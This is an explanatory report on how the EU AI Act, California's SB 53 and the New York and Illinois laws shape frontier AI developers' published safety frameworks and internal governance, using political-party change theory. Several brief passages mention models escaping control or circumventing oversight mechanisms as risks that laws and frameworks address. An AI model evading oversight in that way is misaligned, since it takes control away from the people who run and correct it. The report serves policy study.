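# How regulation changes AI developers' public safety policies and internal governance

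## What the laws require and what a developer can change

Frontier AI regulation governs the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The European Union's AI Act began to apply to these models in August 2025, and a California law took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed laws that take effect in January 2027. All four laws address the risk of severe harm from a model, such as by helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping the control of the people who run it.

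Several developers had published documents about these harms before any law applied. Two examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in which each company explains which dangerous abilities it tests for and what precautions it takes when it finds them. In their statute's findings, California's legislators called such frameworks an industry best practice but said that not all developers reported enough. The new laws therefore applied to companies that had already made public promises and had some internal arrangement for keeping them.

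### Policy, structure and conduct

A law can change three things about a developer: its public safety policy, its internal governance structure and its conduct. The policy is the document in which the developer tells the public how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The governance structure consists of the roles, committees, reporting lines, decision rights and complaint channels through which the developer makes decisions about risk, and conduct is what its staff do.

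A developer can change its policy, its structure or its conduct. For example, a company about to release a model with a good grasp of chemistry changes its policy if it promises on its website to test whether each new model can help with chemical weapons. It changes its structure if the board gives the head of safety the right to block a release. It changes its conduct if the head of safety reads the test results and holds the model back for three weeks.

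Any of these can happen without the others. A company might publish the promise and run no tests, or it might run the tests for years without mentioning them. Sociologists use the word "decoupling" for a gap between what an organisation formally adopts and what it does. Outsiders have trouble seeing such a gap. They can read a new policy on the day it appears, but they learn about a reporting line only when the company describes it, an employee talks or a regulator looks, and they often learn about conduct after something has gone wrong. Published documents therefore record changes in policy more fully than changes in reporting lines or conduct.

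The documents are either voluntary policies, which no law requires, or compliance frameworks, which developers write to meet a legal duty. The two named above are voluntary policies. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework are examples of compliance frameworks.

### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act covers all kinds of artificial intelligence, but only one part of it concerns frontier developers. That part deals with general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other firms can build into their own products. It adds stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", which are identified in practice by the amount of computation used to train them. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff from the research organisation METR, puts the threshold at 10^25 arithmetic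 operations. A company that has used at least that many to train a model deployed in the EU must meet the Act's safety requirements, unless the European AI Office, the European Commission department responsible for the Act, grants it a waiver.

Under Article 55 of the Act, such a company must evaluate its model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and secure the model and its physical infrastructure. The article does not require the company to publish a safety policy, and it does not mention a safety officer or committee. It sets out what the company must achieve but lets the company decide how to organise the work.

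Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The AI Office published the final version on 10 July 2025, according to *EU AI Act* by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Independent experts prepared the Code, and signing is voluntary. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories agree to define who is responsible for systemic risk at all levels of the company, give risk staff adequate resources and independence, let employees challenge decisions about risk, and keep channels open for raising concerns. Latham & Watkins warned that the Code's guidelines for compliance and audit structures may conflict with a company's existing processes and ideas of who is responsible for what.

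Signing the Code gives a developer a weaker legal benefit than meeting a harmonised standard would. Harmonised standards are technical standards that European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request. Under *Article 55*, a developer that meets one gets a "presumption of conformity" for the duties the standard covers. This presumption, which European product law often grants, means that the authorities assume a company complies unless there is evidence that it does not. Until a harmonised standard exists, a developer may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but it must still show that it meets the Code's terms.

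The Code has some influence even on developers that decline to sign it, because they have to show compliance another way. The Commission's guidelines, which Kodama and Chen quote, suggest a gap analysis that compares the company's own measures with those in the Code, and warn that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, with special rules for models already on the market by then, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Enforcement starts in August 2026. The EU has since amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports. This regulation postpones the deadlines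 for high-risk AI systems, a separate category, to 2027 and 2028. News of a "delay to the AI Act" refers to this regulation and is misleading for frontier models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the regulation also expands the AI Office's enforcement role.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. The law applies above 10^26 operations of training compute, including later fine-tuning, which is ten times the European threshold. Every developer above the California threshold must publish a short report with each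 new model and report serious incidents. Heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" on its website. The statute, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten topics for the framework. They include the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the precautions that follow, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), and the risks of using a model inside the company before release. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage.

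The developer has to comply with its own framework, and the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The developer can still weaken a promise in the framework, but it has to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

SB 53 also requires a large developer to run an internal process through which employees who work on risk can anonymously report a danger or a breach of the law. The developer must give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation. It must also share the reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except where the allegation concerns one of them.

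New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, originally differed from California's law but now closely resembles it. The governor signed the act on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert by the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced all of the operative text and moved the starting date from the ninetieth day after enactment to 1 January 2027. In the New York State Senate's text, the thresholds and the framework's ten topics match California's, but a developer has to describe "in detail" how it handles those topics. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the scheme and can make further rules. The amended act has no section on staff complaints.

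The third law is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Its main novelty, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, is that a large developer must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year. The Act bars any financial interest between the auditor and the developer, and any payment that depends on the audit's result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

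Lawyers disagree about whether the three state laws form a single standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard, while Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork. The first description fits the safety framework better, because its ten topics are nearly word for word the same in all three statutes. One document written with the detail that New York requires could therefore satisfy all three. "Patchwork" better describes the rules on filings, deadlines and audits, which vary by state.

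### The duties side by side

The table lists the main legal duties of the largest developers as of early October 2026. The ceiling on European fines comes from Article 101 of the AI Act as adopted in 2024.

| Law | What the developer must publish | What must exist inside the firm | What it must report to government | Maximum penalty | Adoption, application, enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
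| EU AI Act | A summary of training content; no safety policy | Model evaluation, risk mitigation and cybersecurity; no particular office or committee | Serious incidents, without undue delay | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Adopted 13 June 2024; applies from 2 August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Code of Practice (signatories only) | Summaries of its safety framework and model reports, where needed to assess or mitigate risk | Defined responsibilities, adequate and independent risk staff, channels for concerns, protection from retaliation | Its framework and model reports; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | None of its own; the AI Act's fines apply to breaches of the Act | Published 10 July 2025; signatories follow it from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
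| California SB 53 | A safety framework; changes to it, with reasons; a report with each new model | An anonymous channel for risk staff, with quarterly reports to officers and directors | Critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; quarterly summaries of risk from internal use | $1 million per violation | Signed 29 September 2025; applies and enforceable from 1 January 2026 |
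| New York RAISE Act | As in California, with the framework "in detail" | Three contacts for the authorities; no staff channel | Critical incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger; quarterly summaries; a statement of ownership every two years | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day for a missing ownership statement | Signed 19 December 2025, amended 27 March 2026; applies and enforceable from 1 January 2027 |
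| Illinois SB 315 | As in California, plus a summary and redacted copy of the yearly audit | An anonymous channel as in California; three contacts for the authorities; access for the auditor | As in New York, with the ownership statement every year; the redacted audit report | As in New York | Signed 6 July 2026; in force from 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |

Similar entries can have different reporting triggers. Under the Code, a signatory reports a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, and Kodama and Chen give the theft of model weights as an example of such a breach. Under the three state laws, the theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a developer's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer might have to report the theft to the EU but not to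 California.

The penalties also scale differently. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law treats as large, and a smaller share for bigger companies. The European maximum rises with turnover. A long breach could cost more than $1 million under SB 53 because it may involve several violations, but the fine alone gives the leading companies little reason to reorganise, given their revenues.

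### Documents, structure and the duty in between

Most of the entries in the table are documents that developers have to write: frameworks, model reports, summaries, notices and ownership statements. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes that law as a set of disclosure and transparency obligations. A company with a good voluntary policy could meet many of these duties by editing what it already had. This is codification, the writing of existing practice into law, and it requires little new from developers who already follow the practice.

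A smaller group of duties directly affects a developer's internal structure. The clearest example is the anonymous reporting channel required in California and Illinois, because someone has to receive and investigate the complaints, write the monthly updates and inform the directors. The Code's provisions on responsibilities and the independence of risk staff also concern structure, but they bind only developers that sign it. New York's requirement of three contacts is minimal by comparison.

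The ninth topic of the state frameworks requires the developer to describe how it approaches "instituting internal governance practices", but none of the three statutes prescribes what those practices are. A company could answer with an existing committee, a new one, or a paragraph about shared responsibility. The duty to comply with the framework also covers this topic, however. If the company writes that a safety committee reviews every release, then a release without that review breaks the law, even though the company chose that requirement itself.

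The company's lawyers have a reason to keep its commitments modest, because a precise account of who decides what creates more ways to be in breach than a vague one. The most careful developer may therefore end up with the heaviest obligations. New York's requirement for detail discourages vagueness from 2027. The Illinois audit does the same from 2028, since the auditor's report must assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the requirements. Illinois does not require a developer to appoint a safety executive, but a developer without one will have to explain itself to an auditor and then publish the auditor's findings. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification.

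The laws set the fewest rules for conduct. The AI Act requires developers to mitigate systemic risk. The three state laws forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk and require a company to follow its own framework. California and Illinois also forbid retaliation against risk staff who report such a risk, but New York does not. None of the three state laws sets a level of danger at which a developer must keep a model off the market. In those states, a model's release still depends mainly on the developer's own policy and the people it chose to make the decision.

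The laws do not specify whether a developer's public safety policy or its internal governance must change first. A company may publish a new policy and then set up the offices to carry it out, or it may set up the offices first, since a binding promise is risky until someone has the job of keeping it. Illinois leaves time for either order, with almost eighteen months between the governor's signature and the duty to publish a framework. A company can make an anticipatory change, one that it makes because a law is coming, at any point in that period.

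Developers may respond differently to the same legal duty. When its aims conflict, a developer that puts revenue first may look for the cheapest document that complies, while one that puts safety or its standing with governments first may use the same clause as a reason to reorganise. Political scientists have a theory about a similar problem in political parties. It holds that an external shock, meaning an outside event strong enough to make an organisation reconsider its methods, has the greatest effect when it touches the organisation's primary goal. It is not yet clear whether the theory also applies to AI developers, which have investors and customers rather than voters and members.

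## The theory of party change and what it predicts for an AI developer

In *An Integrated Theory of Party Goals and Party Change*, Harmel and Janda (1994) set out to explain why a political party changes its strategy, organisation or positions on issues. They treated each change as a specific decision that people inside the party make because of the party's goals, whereas much of the earlier literature described parties adapting gradually as society changed. In *An Integrated Model of National Party Response to European Integration*, Lefkofridi (2008) adapted the theory to the European Union's influence on national parties and explained its steps in detail.

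### How the theory works

The theory assumes that parties resist change. Reorganising a party or rewriting its programme takes money and staff time and may upset the balance of power among its leaders. A party therefore changes only under pressure. Older parties resist more than young ones because their members have come to value the established procedures.

The pressure can come from a new leader, an external shock or a new dominant faction, which is the group that controls things such as the party's money, rules and recruitment. How much a new leader can change depends on how the job became vacant. A leader who takes over after an election defeat has the clearest mandate, while one who succeeds a retiring colleague has less freedom to make changes. The winner of a bitter internal fight will probably make the changes their faction wants but may leave much else alone to avoid more conflict.

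The effect of an external shock depends on which of the party's goals it affects. Parties have several goals, but Harmel and Janda assume that each has a primary one, by which its leaders judge how well it is doing. If an outside event stops the party from reaching that goal, the leaders have to reconsider how the party deals with the world around it. An event that affects only a lesser goal puts them under less pressure, so the broadest changes should come after a shock to the primary goal.

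The shock leads to change only if someone in the party notices it and argues for a response, and the dominant faction agrees. The faction will agree if it expects the change to advance its goals or protect its power. In Lefkofridi's summary, a shock to the party's primary goal creates good conditions for change, but the balance of power inside the party affects the direction and size of the change. Two parties with the same goal may therefore respond differently to the same event.

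### Four goals and their shocks

For a party that puts votes first, the shock is a bad election result. Whether a result is bad depends partly on how rivals did. *Toward A Performance Theory of Change in Political Parties* (Janda, 1990) cites the West German Social Democrats, who raised their share of the vote from 28.8% in 1953 to 31.8% in 1957. But the Christian Democrats and their Bavarian allies gained more and won an absolute majority of seats. Two years later the Social Democrats abandoned their Marxist ideology.

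For a party that puts office first, meaning ministerial posts, the shock is losing its place in government or its appeal as a coalition partner. This can happen without any loss of votes, for example if a former ally collapses or finds another partner.

A party that puts policy first can accept a lost election or time out of government. It suffers a shock when something makes its members doubt that its main positions are correct or important. Electoral success can unsettle such a party more than defeat. Harmel, Heo and colleagues suggest in *Performance, Leadership, Factions and Party Change* that an unexpectedly good result might strengthen members who want a more pragmatic, vote-seeking approach.

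The fourth goal is internal democracy, meaning that ordinary members take part in decisions and power is widely spread. Green parties are the usual example. For a party with this goal, the shock is a change in the membership or a demand from members for a larger say, and it can alter both the party's organisation and its policies.

Strom (1990), in *A Behavioral Theory of Competitive Political Parties*, explains how the first three goals compete. He describes a party's behaviour, B, as a weighted sum of vote-seeking (V), office-seeking (O) and policy-seeking (P):

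B = w₁V + w₂O + w₃P, where w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1

Because the weights add up to 1, a party that gives more weight to one goal must give less to the others. In coalition talks, for instance, a party may accept fewer ministries in return for more influence over policy. A party that governs also tends to lose votes at the next election, since voters can compare its record with its promises. Leaders in Strom's model value votes only because votes bring office or influence later. Their choice between office now and votes later therefore depends on how much they care about the future.

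Strom treats internal democracy as something leaders concede to get help, not as a separate goal. A party that relies on volunteers asks them to work now for rewards that arrive only if it wins office, and they may doubt that the leaders will keep their word. Leaders can make the promise more credible by giving up some control, for example by letting activists decide policy. The party then pursues policy more strongly at the expense of votes and office. State funding weakens this effect because it helps leaders pay for media campaigns instead of relying on volunteers.

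### Tests on British, German and American parties

To test their theory, Harmel and Janda gathered yearly data on 19 parties in the United States, Britain, Germany and Denmark for *Longitudinal Study of Party Change, 1950-1990*. In 1995, Harmel and colleagues published the first results, which covered three British and three German parties that had made 210 changes to their organisation or issue positions over the four decades. They first looked for changes that came soon after a bad election, then asked whether a new leader or a new dominant faction could explain the rest.

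Bad election results could explain a substantial share of the changes, but every party also made many changes that election results could not explain. Harmel and colleagues concluded that a bad result was neither necessary nor sufficient for change, and that new leaders and factions explained some of the other changes. The test was demanding for these internal causes because the researchers credited a change to the defeat when it followed both a defeat and a new leader. A change soon after an election may still have another cause, so the share they credited to elections is better read as an upper limit.

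Janda, Harmel and colleagues (1995), in *Changes in Party Identity*, ran a narrower test on election manifestos, which set out what parties stand for. They studied eight parties in Britain, Germany and the United States from the 1950s to the 1980s. An earlier project had sorted the sentences of each manifesto, or the paragraphs of most German ones, into 54 topics. Janda and colleagues compared 78 pairs of successive manifestos by correlating the shares of space they gave to each topic. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match in emphasis. The average was 0.41, and the pairs ranged from 0.89 for the American Democrats in 1960 and 1964 to −0.20 for the British Liberals in 1955 and 1959.

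They also graded each election from the party's point of view, on a five-step scale from "calamitous" to "triumphal". Of the 19 pairs with the lowest correlations, 15 spanned a disappointing or calamitous election. They set aside two of the four exceptions because the Christian Democrats' 1957 and 1961 brochures were very short, with only 52 and 43 coded sentences, which left 15 out of 17 pairs.

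This is a strong association. Bad results made up 32 of the 70 that the researchers graded, so about eight of the 17 overhauls would have followed a bad result if election results had made no difference. The researchers chose their cut-off for a low correlation arbitrarily, but the average correlations for all the pairs fit the same pattern, rising from 0.31 after calamitous elections to 0.55 after triumphal ones. But fewer than half of the bad results led to a major overhaul. One of the two remaining exceptions, the British Liberals, fits another part of the theory because the party had replaced its leader between the two manifestos.

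The study measured what parties emphasised, which Janda and colleagues call packaging, and not their actual positions or organisation. The emphases in the German Social Democrats' 1983 and 1987 manifestos had a correlation of 0.78, although the political scientist Thomas Poguntke told the researchers that the party had moved a long way towards the Greens on ecology and nuclear disarmament. Janda and colleagues assumed that packaging is generally easier to change than substance, because a party can play down an awkward issue without an internal fight over its position. Similarly, an AI developer could rewrite most of its safety policy without changing the level of danger at which it promises to act.

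### How the European Union changed national parties

The EU's influence on national parties resembles regulation more closely than an election defeat does. EU institutions change the conditions in which a party works, and the party must decide whether to respond. Robert Ladrech argued in 2002 that the challenge could be minor, such as having to build relationships with new institutions, or could affect the party's ability to reach its essential goals.

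Lefkofridi developed this idea into a model with two levels, awareness and action. A party is aware when it notices the EU and considers what the EU means for its interests. It acts when it changes its policies or organisation, which in the model happens only if the EU affects its primary goal. Awareness varies within a party, since representatives who work at EU level know more about the EU than ordinary members do. The model is a theoretical proposal, mainly useful for distinguishing a party that talks about an outside pressure from one that changes because of it.

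Researchers have mostly studied party programmes and party organisation separately. Some measured how much attention party platforms gave to Europe, while Poguntke and colleagues (2007) asked whether European integration had shifted power inside parties. They expected party leaders and EU specialists to gain power at the expense of ordinary members of parliament and middle-level officials. Lefkofridi reports that they found leaders had gained power, mainly where that power came with a place in national government, but found little evidence that the specialists had gained any.

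That result matters for the order of change because expertise in a new set of rules brought little power over the party's decisions. Lefkofridi argues that leaders respond to outside pressure in ways that preserve their position, and that they avoid altering the arrangements that give them power. She also criticises a later study by Ladrech for looking only at organisation, since a party may respond through its policies instead. On her account, a party under pressure from the EU could rewrite its programme and leave its power structure mostly unchanged.

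Janda considered how parties change when a state changes the rules of competition. If a party reorganises before the first election under a new voting system, the new rules are a direct cause. If it reorganises only after doing badly in that election, the rules are an indirect cause, because the poor result prompted the change. Janda notes that his theory, that poor performance leads parties to change, cannot explain the first, anticipatory kind of change because the party has not yet performed poorly.

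### Predictions for a developer

These political scientists wrote about parties, and applying their work to AI developers is an inference by analogy. The table's first two columns give the goals and shocks in Harmel and Janda's theory. The other three are inferences that do not appear in the original works.

| Party's primary goal | Shock to the party | Developer's counterpart | Law that would act as a shock | What the law would change first |
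|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | A bad election result | Revenue and market share | One that could block sales or impose fines large enough to affect profits | The public safety policy, at the lowest cost that protects sales |
| Office | Loss of a place in government or of coalition partners | Standing with government | One that gives officials a new test of which developers are cooperative | The public safety policy, before the law applies |
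| Policy | Loss of confidence in the party's main positions | The stated mission | One that exposes faults in the company's approach to safety | The substance of the policy, such as its danger thresholds |
| Internal democracy | A change in the membership or its demands | The say of staff | One that gives staff new means to challenge decisions | Internal governance, starting with complaint channels |

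A developer that puts revenue first should react more strongly when more money is at stake. The AI Act's turnover-based fines could be a shock to it, whereas SB 53's much smaller ones probably would not be. If the penalties were small, the company would publish the required document and otherwise carry on as before. Even if a law threatened its sales, it would still start by rewriting its safety policy, because customers and regulators can read the new policy at once and the rewrite disrupts few people inside the firm. It would reorganise if the new policy failed to remove the threat.

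The theory predicts that a developer that cares most about its standing with government would change its policy earlier, because waiting for the deadline would earn it little goodwill. Office-seeking parties may soften their commitments to become acceptable to partners, and a developer might likewise adopt the wording that officials prefer while they are still drafting the law. The theory also predicts that if a new government disliked safety rules, the same developer would weaken its policy as far as the law allowed, even if its products and their risks had not changed.

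For a developer that puts its mission first, a law that demands what the company already believes in is not a shock. The company would probably codify its existing practices and change little in its policy or structure. A law could still have a large effect if complying with it revealed a mistake. For example, if an outside audit showed that the company's tests missed the dangers they were designed to find, the company should change its tests and thresholds first, whatever the size of the fine. If the law contradicted the company's beliefs and gave it no reason to doubt them, the company might keep its policy where it legally could and accept the commercial cost, as strong policy-seeking parties accept electoral losses.

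If a company's main goal is to give staff a say in decisions, its structure should change before its policy. Such a company would probably treat the anonymous channel that California and Illinois require as a reason to give staff a larger part in decisions. New rules on who decides could then lead to a different policy. Strom's account of volunteers suggests that managers with other goals would also concede this power if the company depended on people who cared about its mission, were hard to replace and doubted management's promises.

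Several of the theory's predictions apply whichever goal a developer puts first. In both the theory and the test by Harmel and colleagues, new leaders and factions play a role in party change. This suggests that a law would have more effect on a developer if it coincided with a new chief executive or a shift of power among founders, investors and senior researchers. The theory also implies that a younger developer would change more readily than an older one under the same pressure.

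The original works conflict on whether policy or structure changes first. Janda ranks what parties change, roughly from least to most resistant: tactics, organisational structure, long-standing positions on issues, identity and basic goals. This ranking puts structural change before policy change. Lefkofridi argues that leaders protect the arrangements that give them power, which suggests that policy changes first.

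The two can be reconciled if policy and structure each include easy changes and hard ones. Rewording a safety policy is easy because it is close to a change of tactics, and appointing a compliance officer is easy because it adds a post without taking power from anyone. Lowering the danger level at which the company would stop a release is harder because it changes a long-standing position, and giving a safety committee a veto over releases is harder because it takes power from the chief executive. This suggests that a developer would first change its policy's wording and add advisory posts, and only later change the policy's substance and who has the right to decide. Poguntke and colleagues' results suggest a related prediction, that executives who deal with governments would gain more influence from regulation than compliance specialists would.

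Testing any of these predictions requires evidence of a developer's primary goal that is independent of its response to the law. Strom suggests identifying a party's goals from its behaviour. But if an observer inferred that a developer put revenue first because it had published a minimal framework, that framework could not also count as evidence for the theory. The observer has to infer the goal from earlier choices, such as what the company gave up when revenue, its mission and the wishes of its staff or of the government conflicted.

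## How regulation changes published safety policies

Since 2023, regulation has changed what AI developers publish about safety. California and the EU turned some existing industry practices into legal duties. Anthropic and OpenAI then wrote separate documents to meet those duties and kept their voluntary policies. OpenAI's new document also covers harmful manipulation, a risk that the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to address. There is less evidence that the laws have led companies without a safety policy to publish one.

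### From voluntary practice to legal duty

Capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which a developer promises to take extra precautions, are a good example of codification. METR first proposed policies built around such thresholds, and Anthropic adopted one, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in 2023. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes the RSP as a set of "if-then" commitments, under which Anthropic would put a certain safeguard in place or pause if a model reached a certain ability. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that records changes to companies' safety policies and what it regards as violations of them.

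At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, companies signed an international pledge to set risk thresholds and to apply specific precautions when a model crossed them. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) reports that in September 2024 only four companies had published safety frameworks, and another 13 had pledged at Seoul to produce one before the Paris summit in February 2025.

Regulators then built on the companies' own safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) explains that signatories of the EU's Code must give the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for managing risk. In California, the expert group formed after the veto of SB 1047 also started from the companies' frameworks. According to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, the group noted that many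 companies had published thresholds that would trigger safety measures, but it considered much of the industry's transparency performative. SB 53 required large developers to address both the thresholds and the safety measures in their frameworks.

Developers' safety commitments have gained legal force. Anthropic could drop its 2023 commitments at any time, and companies faced no fine for ignoring the Seoul pledge. Under SB 53, a large developer can be fined for breaking a commitment in its own framework. But neither the Code nor SB 53 sets the level of danger at which precautions must begin, so each developer still chooses its own thresholds.

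The requirements that became law also tended to be ones that companies were already meeting. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that critics called this technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. SB 53 omits the requirement. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, said that the practices the law requires were achievable and that responsible developers already followed them.

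OpenAI has since adopted wording from SB 53 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) quotes the law's requirements to secure "unreleased model weights" and to manage the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", and both phrases appear in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI also credits METR's original proposal there.

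### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. Both companies wrote a new legal document instead of using their existing policy. Anthropic kept the RSP as a voluntary statement of what it considers best practice, including where that goes beyond or differs from the law. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the new document applies the relevant parts of that framework to specific legal obligations.

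The table compares the two pairs. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

| | Anthropic's compliance framework | Anthropic's RSP (voluntary) | OpenAI's compliance framework | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Cyber offence, CBRN, sabotage and loss of control | Extreme risks from advanced AI | Cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation, loss of control | The most serious risks as OpenAI defines them, including cyber offence and autonomy |
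| Thresholds | Risk tiers, with no binding safeguards attached, according to Gallagher | Safeguards for each threshold, or a pause; version 3.0 dropped the pause in February 2026 | Three tiers for each risk except manipulation | Levels such as "High", which trigger safeguards |
| Scope | Frontier models, for SB 53 and other legal duties | Whatever Anthropic decides | Models that Californian or EU law covers | No legal compute threshold |
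| Changes | Anthropic must publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | The board approves them (version 2.2) | OpenAI must publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days, and reviews the text at least yearly | OpenAI decides |

OpenAI's compliance framework and its Preparedness Framework differ most clearly in scope. The compliance framework covers released models that meet the legal definitions and some that OpenAI uses internally, where the concern is that the model might evade oversight. The Preparedness Framework does not depend on the amount of computation, so OpenAI could apply it to a small but dangerous model that the laws don't cover.

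The compliance framework's definition of severe harm uses SB 53's figures for deaths and damage but omits serious injuries. OpenAI introduces its figures with "including", so the narrower wording may not matter in practice.

For biological and chemical threats, OpenAI places a model in Tier 2 if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A model reaches Tier 3 if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. For cyber offence, a model reaches the top tier if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems on its own. OpenAI calls its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI systems that improve themselves.

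OpenAI is less definite about what it will do when a model reaches a tier. It promises "appropriate" safeguards and says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. But it does not specify that level, and it judges the evidence holistically when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. An outsider with access to the records could check whether OpenAI had run its tests, but would struggle to prove that it had accepted too much risk.

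The rules on changes also differ between the documents in each pair. OpenAI must keep a public log of material changes to its compliance framework, but says only that it will continue to use and develop the Preparedness Framework. Similarly, when Anthropic removed the RSP's commitment to pause, it was not using the RSP to comply with SB 53.

A developer that splits its safety policy into a legally required framework and a voluntary policy decides which promises the state can enforce as part of the framework. The voluntary policy still carries some legal risk, because SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk wherever the developer makes them.

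### What the Code added

OpenAI defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, for example through influence operations or election interference. It estimates the severity and probability of harm for the other three risks in its compliance framework, but not for this one. It has set no tiers for manipulation, calls its approach "exploratory" and says its work on how to assess the risk is at an early stage.

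OpenAI's Preparedness Framework probably did not cover manipulation in 2025. Stelling and colleagues examined 12 companies' frameworks that year, and only Google DeepMind's covered all four of the areas they looked for: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. OpenAI's framework must have left out at least one of these, and the company's remark in 2026 about being at an early stage suggests that manipulation was missing. The Code therefore seems to have led OpenAI to include manipulation in what it publishes, though so far without a test or limit for it.

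OpenAI argues that monitoring after release suits many manipulation risks better than testing before release. This is plausible for influence campaigns, which may consist of thousands of messages that each look harmless. But thresholds are meant to guide decisions about whether to hold a model back, and a developer that relies only on monitoring has no basis for holding one back.

The EU's procedural rules produced more definite commitments. OpenAI now promises to decide every six months whether to update the safety report on its most capable models, and an auditor could check whether it made each decision on time. It will skip the update if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model is considered at least similarly safe. It also promises to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to think its case for accepting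 the model's risks no longer holds.

When Anthropic announced its compliance framework, it listed cyber offence, CBRN threats, sabotage and loss of control, but not manipulation. Anthropic presented the document mainly as a response to SB 53, whereas OpenAI wrote its own for both SB 53 and the Code. This fits the view that OpenAI's document includes manipulation because of the European rules.

### Companies that had no policy

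The number of companies with published frameworks rose from four in September 2024 to 12 by the end of 2025. The Seoul pledge explains this increase better than legislation does. Stelling and colleagues selected their 12 companies because they had kept the pledge. The timing of xAI's policy also fits the pledge, since the company published a draft in February 2025, when the pledge fell due, and a fuller version in August, six months late. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models also began that August, so the law may have influenced the fuller version, but the timing alone does not show that it did.

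Six other companies made the pledge but had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made the pledge nor published a framework.

Mistral has since signed the Code, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). If one of its models counts as a systemic risk, Mistral will have to give the AI Office a safety framework. But the Code requires a public summary only where one is needed to assess or mitigate risk. The law could therefore lead Mistral to write the safety framework it promised at Seoul without publishing it.

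SB 53 puts more pressure on large developers to publish, but a small company with no policy can continue without one.

### How firm the promises are

The most detailed evidence on the wording of safety policies comes from Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI. They scored the 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four areas of equal weight: how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them and decides what is acceptable, how it treats them, and how it governs this work.

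A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the topic and 100% if its treatment was exemplary. Firm commitments ("we will") earned more than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two others checked the scores for consistency across companies.

| Company | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
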